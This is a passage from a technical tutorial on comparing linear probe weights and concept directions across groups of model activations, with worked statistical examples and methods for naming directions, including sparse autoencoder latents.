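on both groups together. In B, only b + w·h remains, so w = w_B. In A, the weights are w + d, so w + d = w_A and therefore d = w_A − w_B. As Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, points out, a joint model with an interaction for every variable is equivalent to separate regressions. If only some coordinates get an interaction, the groups must share the weights on the rest, and d is no longer exactly the difference between the separate fits.

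Because the two groups are independent samples, the standard error of a difference in one weight is

SE(w_A − w_B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Allison's example uses records of 301 male and 177 female biochemists and predicts whether an assistant professor won promotion in a given year. Two of the logistic coefficients were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Men | Women | Difference | Difference / SE |
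|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 0.074 (0.012) | 0.034 (0.013) | 0.040 (0.017) | 2.3 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 (0.061) | 0.055 (0.072) | 0.161 (0.094) | 1.7 |

The difference for articles is significant at the 5% level. The coefficient for college selectivity is significant for men but not for women, yet the difference between the two coefficients isn't significant. So a concept's weight being significant in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

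It makes more sense to choose a few concept directions beforehand and compare the weights on those than to test every coordinate of an activation this way. With 4,096 coordinates and no real differences, a 5% test would still give about 205 false positives on average.

#### How much disagreement noise produces

The standard error formula requires an unpenalised fit and many more examples than coordinates, and most probes don't meet these conditions. Researchers can instead refit the probe on different samples of texts from the same group and see how much the weights change. They should judge any difference between groups against that variation.

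Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured how reliably a sentiment direction can be estimated in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They wrote the direction as the mean difference in activations between pleased and annoyed messages, paired across 25 topics, and computed it in four language models. They repeatedly split the held-out topics into two halves and took the cosine between the directions from each half. At the last token of natively written texts, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 for English and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

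If a direction barely agrees with itself across samples, it can't agree well with a direction from another group. Said and colleagues use a classical formula for how much noise should lower a cosine. If r_A and r_B are the split-half cosines in the two groups, directions that are truly identical should have a measured cosine of about

√(g(r_A) × g(r_B)), where g(r) = 2r/(1 + r)

For values of 0.8 in English and 0.1 in Yoruba, the formula gives √(0.89 × 0.18), or about 0.40, so a cosine of 0.4 between those languages would not be evidence that they represent sentiment differently. The formula assumes that the errors in the two groups are unrelated, which Said and colleagues warn may be false. When they compared native texts in Hausa and Yoruba with the same texts translated into English and back, the cosine exceeded the formula's value in all 15 comparisons, presumably because the two versions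 share content and so have related errors.

A high cosine can also occur because both sets of weights reflect the same unintended property. For one model with Yoruba texts, averaging over tokens at layer 2 gave a split-half cosine of 0.94, but the sentiment direction at that layer had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

#### What penalties do to the difference

A penalty shrinks the difference between the two groups' weights by an amount that depends on how the researcher parameterises the model. Suppose the target is a number, one coordinate has variance 1 in both groups, and unpenalised regressions give slopes of 2 in A and 1 in B. We minimise half the mean squared error in A, plus half the mean squared error in B, plus half the sum of the squared coefficients (λ = 1).

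| Penalised coefficients | Slope in A | Slope in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The two separate slopes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's slope and A's deviation from it | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A's slope and B's deviation from it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A shared slope and an equal deviation up and down | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Swapping the baseline group changes the difference from 0.6 to exactly zero on the same data. A penalised interaction term should therefore treat the groups symmetrically, as in the last row.

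Group size matters too if the loss is summed over examples. Suppose the unpenalised slope is 2 in both groups, A has 900 examples and B has 100, and both fits use λ = 100. The penalised slopes are 2 × 900/1,000 = 1.8 in A and 2 × 100/200 = 1 in B. Averaging the loss over examples avoids this problem if λ is the same for both groups.

### Same shift, different correlations

Weights depend on the covariance of the activations, so two probes can differ even when the property moves the activations in exactly the same way in both groups. The two-channel example from the last section shows how large the effect can be. Let true and false statements have the mean difference Δ = (3, 0) in both groups, with these covariances:

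Σ_A = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

Σ_B = [[1.02, 0.30], [0.30, 0.15]]

The only change is the sign of the correlation between the channels. The Fisher discriminants are

w_A = Σ_A⁻¹Δ ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

w_B = Σ_B⁻¹Δ ≈ (7.1, −14.3)

The two probes' weight vectors differ by (0, 28.6) and have a cosine of −0.6. They have the same weight on channel 1, which differs between true and false statements. Channel 2 doesn't differ between true and false statements, and both probes use it only to cancel noise. Their weights on it are opposite because the noise has the opposite sign in B. Interpreting the difference in weights as a concept would lead to the wrong conclusion that channel 2 counts towards truth in one group and against it in the other.

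The activation patterns are (1, 0) in both groups, so comparing them gives the right answer here. For the Fisher discriminant, this means comparing the two mean differences.

Another remedy is to use the average of Σ_A and Σ_B, called a *pooled covariance*, for both groups. Here the average has zeros off the diagonal, and both probes then have weights of about (2.9, 0). With a pooled covariance, the weights can differ between groups only if the mean differences do. However, the probes can no longer cancel each group's own noise, and the error rate rises from 1% to 6.9%. Pooled weights are therefore suitable for comparing the groups but not for building the best detector in each.

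### Unexplained variation changes the scale

Logistic weights have another problem that would remain even if the covariances were identical. Allison explains it by supposing that a yes-or-no outcome depends on a hidden continuous quantity:

y* = α + βx + σε

Suppose y* = βx + σε, and the outcome is "yes" when y* exceeds a threshold. x is the feature we measured, ε is random noise with a fixed distribution, and σ sets how much of the outcome depends on things we didn't measure. We can't determine the units of y* from the data, so logistic regression fixes them by setting σ to 1. The slope it estimates is therefore β/σ.

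If β is 2 in both groups but σ is 1 in A and 2 in B, the estimated slopes are 2 and 1. The feature has the same effect on the hidden quantity in both groups, but B's outcomes depend more on other influences than A's do.

Omitting a variable can cause this even if it is uncorrelated with the feature of interest. In *Logistic Regression*, Mood (2010) simulated data in which one variable had a true coefficient of 1.00, then left a second, uncorrelated variable out of the model. When the omitted variable's coefficient was 0.5, 1 or 2, the first variable's estimate averaged 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61, respectively. In a linear regression, leaving out an uncorrelated variable doesn't bias the slope.

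The scale factor multiplies every weight by the same amount, so it doesn't change the direction of w, the ratios between its entries or their signs. It therefore doesn't affect the cosine between two probes, but it does affect their lengths and the entries of w_A − w_B. Probe lengths are also hard to compare because they depend on other factors, such as the penalty and, if the clusters are perfectly separable, when the optimiser stopped.

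Allison's remedy is to let σ differ between the groups and test whether any differences between the coefficients remain. At least one coefficient has to be assumed equal in both groups, because the model has no unique solution if σ and every coefficient can differ. For the biochemists, a model with equal effects but unequal σ estimated that the unexplained standard deviation was 26% lower for men than for women. Letting all the coefficients differ didn't improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13), and the difference between the coefficients for published articles was no longer significant. Men's apparent twofold advantage could be due to women's promotions depending more on unrecorded factors.

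Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, dispute that this is a problem. They imagine two flawless randomised experiments in which a treatment multiplies the odds of success by 6 in one group and by 4 in the other, and argue that it is correct to conclude that the treatment has a larger effect on success in the first group. In their view, the hidden quantity matters only to someone who is interested in that quantity itself, and that person should try to measure it better.

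For probes, Kuha and Mills's argument depends on what the label is. If the label is naturally binary, such as whether the model refused a request, and we want to know how strongly a feature predicts it, slopes of 2 and 1 are a valid answer. But they don't show that the model gives the feature twice the importance in A, which is how people would usually interpret them. If the label comes from cutting a continuous rating, such as a harmfulness score, at some threshold, we can follow their advice and fit a linear regression to the rating itself.

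### A group may hardly vary on a feature

To estimate how a feature relates to the target, we need examples in which the feature takes different values. If group B consists of legal documents, formality may barely vary within the group, in which case a probe fitted on B can't learn how formality relates to the target.

For a linear regression with one feature, the standard error of the slope is the residual standard deviation divided by the product of √n and the feature's standard deviation. Suppose groups A and B each have 400 examples, a true slope of 1, and a residual standard deviation of 1. If the feature has standard deviation 1 in A and 0.05 in B, the standard error is 0.05 in A and 1 in B, so the estimated slope in B could be −1 or 3.

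A penalty makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. With λ = 0.1 and an averaged loss, the expected slope is 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91 in A and 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.1) = 0.02 in B. Repeated studies would give nearly the same weights, which would suggest that formality matters in A but not in B. Standardising each group separately doesn't help, because it turns equal raw slopes of 1 into standardised slopes of 1 and 0.05. Both groups should therefore use the same means and standard deviations.

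Comparing patterns doesn't solve this problem, because a feature that doesn't vary in a group can't covary with the score there. The only real fix is to add texts that vary on the feature. If that isn't possible, researchers should leave out directions along which either group has almost no variance, and report the omission.

Groups can also vary by similar amounts but cover different parts of a feature's range. If the target is the square of the feature, the slope is about 2 for a group with values near 1 and about 6 for a group with values near 3, although the same rule holds for both. Sarfati and colleagues found something similar in Llama's activations. As the mean of the number list changed, the activations moved along a curve. A probe that could tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. Someone who had split the low and high means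 into two groups might have concluded that the model represents the mean in two ways, when it uses a single curve.

### More of a concept, or a concept that counts for more

Suppose a model refuses the requests in group A more strongly than those in group B. The requests in A may be more harmful on average, or the same amount of harm may lead to a stronger refusal in A. A wage gap between two groups can likewise arise because the groups have different amounts of education or because employers pay them differently for the same education. Economists separate these two sources of the gap with the *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published independently in 1973.

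We fit a linear regression in each group. Let the average harmfulness be 2 in A and 1 in B, let the slopes be 1.5 and 1, and let both intercepts be zero. The average refusal strength is then 2 × 1.5 = 3 in A and 1 × 1 = 1 in B, which is a gap of 2. We can write it as

gap = (2 − 1) × 1 + 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1 + 1

Half the gap comes from A's requests being more harmful on average (the difference in average harm times B's slope), and the other half comes from harm counting for more in A (the difference in slopes times A's average harm).

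The even split depends on using B's slope in the first term. With A's slope, it becomes

gap = (2 − 1) × 1.5 + 1 × (1.5 − 1) = 1.5 + 0.5

Both versions are correct. The first measures how much smaller the gap would be if A's average harmfulness fell to B's level, using B's slope, and the second measures the same thing using A's slope. The ambiguous 0.5 exists only because A has both higher average harmfulness and a steeper slope. Some people average the two versions, which gives 1.25 and 0.75, but reporting both is more informative.

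The part for slopes also depends on where the feature has its zero. If we move the zero, the slopes stay the same and the intercepts change to compensate. Using B's slope for the amounts, we get:

| Position of zero | Averages in A and B | Due to amounts | Due to slopes | Due to intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 units lower | 12 and 11 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| At A's average | 0 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

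The contribution of the slopes can be 0, 1 or 6, depending on where we put the zero of the harm scale. "Harm counts for more in A" describes two lines with different slopes, and the distance between such lines depends on where we measure it. Years of education in a wage regression have a natural zero, but a projection of an activation onto a concept direction usually doesn't, and subtracting the mean is enough to move the zero. The part due to amounts doesn't depend on the zero, and neither does the sum of the parts due to slopes and intercepts, so those are the two numbers to report.

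The decomposition uses the fitted slopes, so any errors in them carry over to it. If the requests in B hardly vary in harmfulness, B's slope for harmfulness is unreliable, and so is any estimate of what would happen if those requests were as harmful as A's. For a logistic probe, the decomposition holds for the average log-odds but not for the average probability.

### Testing each probe on the other group

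Since weights can differ for so many reasons, a more direct approach is to use the probe from A to score the activations in B, and the other way round. This tests whether the direction that detects a property in one group also detects it in the other. For bell-shaped clusters, the result depends on

w_A·Δ_B / √(w_AᵀΣ_B w_A)

which is the gap between the average scores of B's positive and negative examples, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each. In the two-channel example, the probes perform as follows:

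| Probe | Error rate on A | Error rate on B | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A, direction (1, 2) | 1.0% | 18.6% | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Fitted on B, direction (1, −2) | 18.6% | 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Pooled covariance, direction (1, 0) | 6.9% | 6.9% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Each of the first two probes has an AUROC of 0.90 on the other group, even though their cosine is −0.6. The gap w_A·Δ_B is still 3, because Δ_B has no component along channel 2. The transferred probe does worse only because it adds noise in B that it would have removed in A.

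The error rates in the table assume a threshold halfway between the average scores of B's two classes. If all of B's activations are shifted relative to A's, as those of French sentences are relative to English ones, A's intercept may put nearly all of B on one side even when the ordering within B is perfect. Computing the AUROC separately within each group avoids mistaking this shift for poor ordering.

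#### Low cosine with good transfer

The cosine between two probes' weights gives every direction in activation space equal importance, but the probes' scores depend mostly on directions in which the activations vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the two activation coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The cosine between the weights is −0.92. But the second coordinate contributes a term with a standard deviation of only 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to each score, so the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.995 and the probes are practically the same detector.

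A better measure of similarity is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same activations:

correlation = w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

This is a cosine that weights each direction by its variance. Its value depends on the activations used to compute Σ, so it is worth calculating with each group's Σ.

A probe can also transfer between groups when the property is encoded redundantly. Suppose the property shifts two uncorrelated coordinates by 3 standard deviations each in both groups, and a sparse probe uses only the first coordinate when fitted in A and only the second when fitted in B. The cosine between the two weight vectors is exactly zero, yet each probe has an AUROC of 0.98 in either group.

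The measurements by Said and colleagues fit this picture, though they compared samples from the same language. In all 23 cases they could compare, logistic weights agreed less between halves of the topics than mean differences did. Sentiment was still predictable above chance for every combination of model, language and extraction method. In one model, the Yoruba mean difference had a split-half cosine of only 0.10, while a probe at the same layer was 62.5% accurate on new topics. That accuracy is well short of good detection, so it shows only that some usable information can remain when the direction is unstable.

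Probes with similar weights can also transfer poorly. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.995. If the second coordinate hardly varies in A but has a standard deviation of 100 in B, the weight of 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the scores in B. If the class means are 3 apart on the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, the first probe's AUROC in B is only 0.58. Good transfer also doesn't prove that the probes detect the intended concept. If true statements are longer than false ones in both languages, a probe that detects only length will also transfer well.

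#### Comparing predicted effects

To see how much a feature matters in each group, it helps to compare changes in predicted probability instead of logistic weights. We raise the feature by a fixed amount for each activation in a group and average the resulting changes in the probe's predicted probability.

A feature can have a larger weight in one group but a smaller effect on the predicted probability there. Suppose a logistic probe's weight on the feature is 2 in group A and 1 in group B. Raising the feature by one unit moves a typical example in A from a probability of 0.90 to 0.985, and a typical example in B from 0.50 to 0.73. The change is smaller in A because the probability there is already close to 1.

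Average probabilities are also much less sensitive to omitted variables. In another of Mood's simulations, whether a student went to university depended on IQ and sex, which were unrelated to each other. Adding sex to the model raised the coefficient for IQ from 0.80 to 0.99, but the average predicted probability at each level of IQ stayed about the same. Predicted effects still depend on the fit, so if a feature barely varies in B, the estimate of its effect there will be unreliable however we express it. The fixed amount should also be a change that occurs in both groups.

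### When the groups come from different models

If A contains activations from one model and B from another, subtracting the weights makes no sense. The two models may have different numbers of coordinates, and even if the numbers match, the first coordinate of one model has no particular connection to the first coordinate of the other. Suppose the second model contains the same information as the first, but with the coordinates swapped and the old second coordinate multiplied by 10. A probe with weights (2, −1) in the first model then corresponds to one with weights (−0.1, 2) in the second. The two probes give every input the same score, but the cosine similarity between their weights is −0.49.

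We first have to align the two models' coordinates, which requires running both models on the same inputs. If a matrix M predicts the first model's activations from the second's, so that h₁ ≈ Mh₂, then the first model's probe weights w₁ become Mᵀw₁ in the second model's coordinates. This is the transpose rule that Sadeghi and Becker use for probe weights. We can then compare Mᵀw₁ with the weights of a probe fitted to the second model's activations.

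Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, align individual concepts instead of whole activations. They worked with image-recognition models and cut the images that a model assigned to one class, such as "barbell", into patches. They then approximated the matrix of the first model's activations as a product:

A₁ ≈ U₁W₁

Each of the ten rows of W₁ is a concept direction, and each column of U₁ gives the strength of one concept in every patch. The second model is run on the same patches, and a linear regression with an L1 penalty predicts U₁ from its activations A₂. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. A score near 1 means the concept is available in the second model as some linear combination of coordinates. Predicting U₁ from the first model's own activations gives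 a baseline for how well the regression can do.

The same method works for a probe. We would predict the probe's score, w₁·h₁, from h₂ and, as with any probe, judge the predictions only by their accuracy on new inputs.

To check the method, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks to recognise birds and pasted a pink square onto some of the images. For the first network, the square appeared only on images of the common eider, on 70% of them. For the second, it appeared on half the images of every species, so it did not help identify the species. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on the test images. The regression detected the difference that the experimenters had built in. One of the first network's concepts responded mainly to the square, and the second network's activations predicted it with a correlation of about zero, although two of the first network's other concepts were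 highly predictable.

In comparisons between standard models, most concepts had similarities above 0.6, but some exceptions were important for a model's decisions. One concept in ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting a barbell. The regression from a small vision transformer overestimated this concept on patches that focused on weight plates and underestimated it on patches with people. That suggests the transformer has no linear feature for this combination, though it clearly registers gym equipment.

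Kondapaneni and colleagues also ran a *replacement test*, because a low correlation might only concern patches where the concept hardly matters. They replaced one concept's strengths in the first model with strengths predicted from the second, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the first model's output layer. As a control, they did the same with strengths predicted from the first model itself. Lower similarity led to larger changes in the first model's output when the concept was important to its decisions, but even a poor prediction made no difference when the concept was unimportant.

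All these experiments used image models. The method could also be used on language models, but Kondapaneni and colleagues left that for later work. The regression needs to be run in both directions, because the second model may predict all of the first model's concepts and still have others that the first model lacks.

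## Turning a direction into named concepts

A weight vector or a mean difference is a list of thousands of numbers. We have to connect that list to a concept people recognise, such as formality, before we can explain how two clusters differ. Several methods do this, but all of them can produce a convincing name for the wrong concept.

We first have to choose which direction to name. Δ and the activation pattern describe how the clusters differ, while the weights w describe what the probe responds to.

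### Reading the inputs with extreme scores

The most direct method needs only a direction and a collection of texts. We score every text along the direction, sort the texts by score, and read those at both ends. A person or a language model then proposes a feature that the texts at one end share and those at the other end lack. Reading only the top texts is risky because the features they share may be just as common at the bottom.

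This method can reveal a confound. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text, using the activation at each text's last token. They applied the probe to 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and punctuation scored highest. In the training data, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

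Extreme scores are also useful when the clusters differ in only a few members. In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) built pairs of image sets that were mostly alike. For example, both sets might contain dogs, but one also included dogs with surfboards and the other dogs with motorcycles. These distinctive images made up about 5% to 50% of the total. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell the sets apart from the activations of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. They then captioned the ten most extreme images from each set and had a language model describe the difference. The average cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the descriptions and the correct answers was 0.47, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff, an earlier method that captions randomly chosen images.

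Reading only the texts with extreme scores can mislead, because they may not be typical of the difference between the clusters. Suppose a text's score is its formality, which has a standard deviation of 1, plus 4 if the text is a legal document. Legal documents make up 1% of both clusters, so the clusters differ only in formality. Among 2,000 texts, about 20 are legal, and about half of those score above 4. Only about 1 in 30,000 other texts scores that high. The ten highest-scoring texts will therefore almost all be legal documents, and a reader would name the direction "legal language". The reader is more likely to notice this mistake if they also sample texts from the middle of the range.

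### Projecting onto the output vocabulary

A language model's last layer multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row uₜ for each token t in its vocabulary. The results, called *logits*, determine the probability of each possible next token. Adding a direction d to the final activation changes the logit of token t by uₜ·d. We can therefore name a direction without using any texts, by listing the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most.

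Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "sorry", "the" and "sure", and a direction changes their logits by 5, 4 and 3. All three changes are positive, but relative to their average they are 1, 0 and −1, so the direction makes "sure" less likely compared with "sorry". We should subtract the average change before reading the list of tokens.

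The calculation describes what happens when an activation moves, so it makes sense for Δ or the pattern but not for the probe's weights w.

This method works best near the end of the model because the projection ignores how later layers transform the activation. A direction for "the user is a child" could change the whole style of an answer without raising any particular token at the layer where we found it. Even at the last layer, the calculation is approximate because most models normalise the activation just before the output layer. The token lists may also reflect what the model is about to write instead of the concept we want. If most prompts in one cluster are answered "yes" and most in the other are answered "no", these words may top the lists whatever else separates the clusters.

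### Comparing the direction with a library of concept vectors

If we already have vectors for many named concepts, we can compute the cosine between each one and our direction and take the closest. We should compare Δ with mean differences, such as the average activation on formal texts minus the average on informal ones, and w with probe weights.

The method always returns a closest match, even if no concept in the library fits. In 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 20,000 random directions would have an absolute cosine of about 0.065. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so coincidental matches can be much closer than that. A better baseline is to split one cluster randomly into two halves, compute the difference between their means and score its best match. If this random split gets equally good matches, the names are uninformative.

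When a word library lacks a concept, a method that uses it can return a related one. Flora and colleagues compared images of dogs with horses to images of dogs with computers, and a version of LatentDiff that uses a word library returned "pasture". This describes a difference between the sets, since horses often stand in pastures, but it isn't the object used to construct them.

The library's vectors can also be mislabeled. The Yoruba direction from the last section nearly coincided with sentence length. If the library labeled that direction "sentiment", any two clusters that differed in sentence length would appear to differ in sentiment.

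### Regressing cluster membership on named concepts

We can also skip the direction and have human raters or a language model score every text on a list of concepts. A regression then predicts cluster membership from the scores and gives each concept a weight. Unlike the methods so far, this one fits all the concepts together, which makes the weights less reliable when concepts are correlated.

Suppose formality and politeness have a correlation of ρ = 0.9 across the texts. Let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with cluster membership, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. If we standardise all three variables, a linear regression gives formality the weight

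w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

and w₂ follows by swapping r₁ and r₂. If both correlations are 0.50, each weight is 0.05/0.19 = 0.26. If they are 0.52 and 0.48 instead, the weights are

w₁ = (0.52 − 0.9 × 0.48) / 0.19 = 0.46

w₂ = (0.48 − 0.9 × 0.52) / 0.19 = 0.06

The concepts are almost equally related to membership, but formality now has more than seven times the weight of politeness. We can see why by adding and subtracting the two formulas:

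w₁ + w₂ = (r₁ + r₂) / (1 + ρ)

w₁ − w₂ = (r₁ − r₂) / (1 − ρ)

The weights sum to 0.53 in both cases. Their difference is ten times the difference between the correlations, because 1 − ρ is 0.1.

Sampling noise can easily produce a change of this size. With 100 texts, the standard error of w₁ − w₂ is about 0.38, so a difference of 0.4 between the weights is hardly more than one standard error. With 10,000 texts, the same difference would be more than ten standard errors, too large to attribute to noise. It would mean that politeness adds little to the prediction once we know formality. The clusters would still differ noticeably in politeness, as the correlation of 0.48 shows.

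L1 and L2 penalties have opposite effects on such a pair. The table uses half the mean squared error as the loss, plus either an L2 penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) with λ = 1 or an L1 penalty of λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) with λ = 0.2.

| Penalty | Weights if the correlations are 0.50 and 0.50 | Weights if they are 0.52 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.46 and 0.06 |
| L2 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.19 and 0.15 |
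| L1 | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.32 and 0 |

The L2 penalty shares the weight between the concepts, because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than a large one and a small one. The L1 penalty keeps the concept with the slightly higher correlation and drops the other. In another sample with correlations of 0.48 and 0.52, it would drop formality instead. If the two concepts were perfectly correlated, any split of a positive total weight between them would have the same L1 penalty, so the choice would depend on the software.

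A short list from an L1 regression may therefore leave out other concepts that differ between the clusters. It helps to report how well each concept predicts membership alone and together with the others. In the uneven example, formality alone explains 27.0% of the variance in membership, politeness alone explains 23.0%, and both together explain 27.1%, so the two are nearly interchangeable. Reporting them as one group, "formal and polite", is more accurate than picking one.

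A concept missing from the list can also distort the result. If the list omits age, but the clusters differ in the age of their texts and older texts are more formal, formality may get the weight that age should have.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of concepts

Writing a list of concepts requires guessing what might differ. *Sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, offer a list that nobody had to write. The encoder computes the strength of each dictionary entry, or *latent*:

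fᵢ = σ(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are the latent's encoder weights and bias, and σ sets negative values to zero. We say that a latent *fires* when fᵢ is above zero. The decoder then reconstructs the activation as

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

where dᵢ is the latent's direction in activation space and c is a constant vector. There are usually many more latents than coordinates, but training makes only a few of them fire on any one activation.

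The latents start without names. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to name them, by showing a language model ten phrases on which a latent fires and ten on which it doesn't, and asking what distinguishes the two sets. The paper used a 65,536-latent autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, in which 61,521 latents already had descriptions.

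People use sparse autoencoder latents to explain what separates two clusters by comparing how often each latent fires in each cluster, by fitting a probe on the latents, or by passing the direction itself through the encoder. These methods can give very different results, and passing the direction through the encoder is unreliable.

#### Comparing how often each latent fires

For each latent, Jiang and colleagues compute the share of texts in each group where it fires on at least one token, then subtract one share from the other. They keep up to 200 latents with the largest differences above 0.03. A language model writes a new description of each latent and condenses the descriptions into at most ten hypotheses. Another model then checks every text for each hypothesised property.

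Latents can pass the 0.03 threshold by chance. If a latent fires on 10% of texts in both groups, and we have 1,000 independent texts from each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013. About 2.5% of such latents would show a difference of more than 0.03, and a large dictionary may contain many of them, so the judge is an important part of the method.

Jiang and colleagues tested the latents on groups with known differences. One collection contained chatbot answers that a language model had rewritten in 13 tones, such as "friendly and personable". The other contained film descriptions grouped by genre. GPT-5 compared the top five latents with the correct answer and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 otherwise. The latents averaged 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. Asking GPT-5 to name the main difference directly from the two groups of texts scored 0.78 for tones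 and 0.90 for genres, so the latents had no clear advantage.

The top latent for an "organized" tone was described as transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which received partial credit. The top latent for an "imaginative" tone was described as groups of people gathering to share stories. This received no credit, though imaginative rewriting could plausibly have produced such scenes.

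Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of single models, such as Grok-4, with those of nine others. The judge confirmed hypotheses based on latents more often than those from a pipeline using only language models, though the two methods had similar success rates when comparing only two groups. The latent-based method used 3.5 million tokens instead of more than 25 million, partly because it could reuse each model's latent activations in every comparison. One confirmed hypothesis was that Grok-4 asks for more context, which it did 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the model with the next highest rate.

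LatentDiff also compares individual latents, but uses the whole distribution of their strengths. For each latent, Flora and colleagues make a histogram for each image set and use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the two differ. The sign of the difference in means shows which set has more of the concept. Because CLIP represents words and images in the same space, they can name each latent by finding the five closest words among 20,000 common English ones.

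In 90 comparisons, the best of the top five latents had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct object, against 0.30 for VisDiff. Taking the best of several guesses raises the score, so 0.55 doesn't mean that a typical latent was that close. Replacing two of the five latents with descriptions based on extreme images raised the average to 0.68. These descriptions helped when the dictionary had no latent for the object.

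Other ways of ranking latents can produce different lists. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a baseline called *SDCV*, which divides the absolute difference between a latent's mean strengths in the two groups by the sum of its variances in those groups. Latents whose strengths vary widely within a group therefore rank lower. But the score also depends on the scale of the strengths. Multiplying them by 10 multiplies the difference by 10 and the variances by 100, so the score falls to a tenth. Dividing by a standard deviation instead of a variance would avoid this.

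#### Fitting a sparse probe on latents

A probe on latents instead identifies a small set of latents that together predict the cluster. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* for properties of texts, such as how many clicks a headline gets. They train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) and select predictive latents, for example with an L1-penalised linear regression. For each selected latent, a language model compares texts on which it fires strongly with texts on which it doesn't fire, and describes the difference. That description is a hypothesis about what predicts the property.

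On synthetic data with known answers, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than other methods. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false hypotheses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for known covariates. For example, if two clusters differ in text length, we can include length in the regression and select latents that improve the prediction beyond what length alone achieves.

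Selecting latents with a sparse probe has the same problems as any sparse regression. A dictionary often has several latents for closely related concepts, and an L1 penalty may keep one and drop the others. The probe may also select suppressors, which are latents that differ little between the clusters but improve the prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in other latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 113 classification tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents with the largest absolute difference in means and fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty. They then tested whether adding these probes to a set of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activations, improved results. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC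 on test data. The latent probes were chosen on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding them didn't help on average with little data or unbalanced classes either, and the latent probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

Latents can help name a difference even if they don't improve detection, so the individual latents are more relevant here. Kantamneni and colleagues examined the best single latent for each task and found several kinds of error.

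| Task | AUROC of the latent | Description or behaviour of the latent | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Italy | 0.989 | "names of researchers and scientific authors" | The description is wrong, since the latent fires on Italian concepts |
| Headlines from the Obama years | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation | The latent seems unrelated to the task |
| AI or human text | 0.82 | Fires mostly on full stops and other punctuation | The latent detects how the texts end |

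In the Italian example, a report based on the description would give a false explanation even though the latent separates the clusters almost perfectly. In the AI-text example, the latent reveals the same flaw in the data as the ordinary probe's highest-scoring tokens do.

A description can also be too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent described as detecting mentions of living rooms. It had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so "the English words *living room*" would have been a better description.

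Sometimes the cluster labels are wrong. One latent that fired on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of 0.76 on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When the latent fired on a sentence labelled "grammatical", the sentence often looked ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, so finding them didn't require an autoencoder.

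#### Decomposing the direction itself

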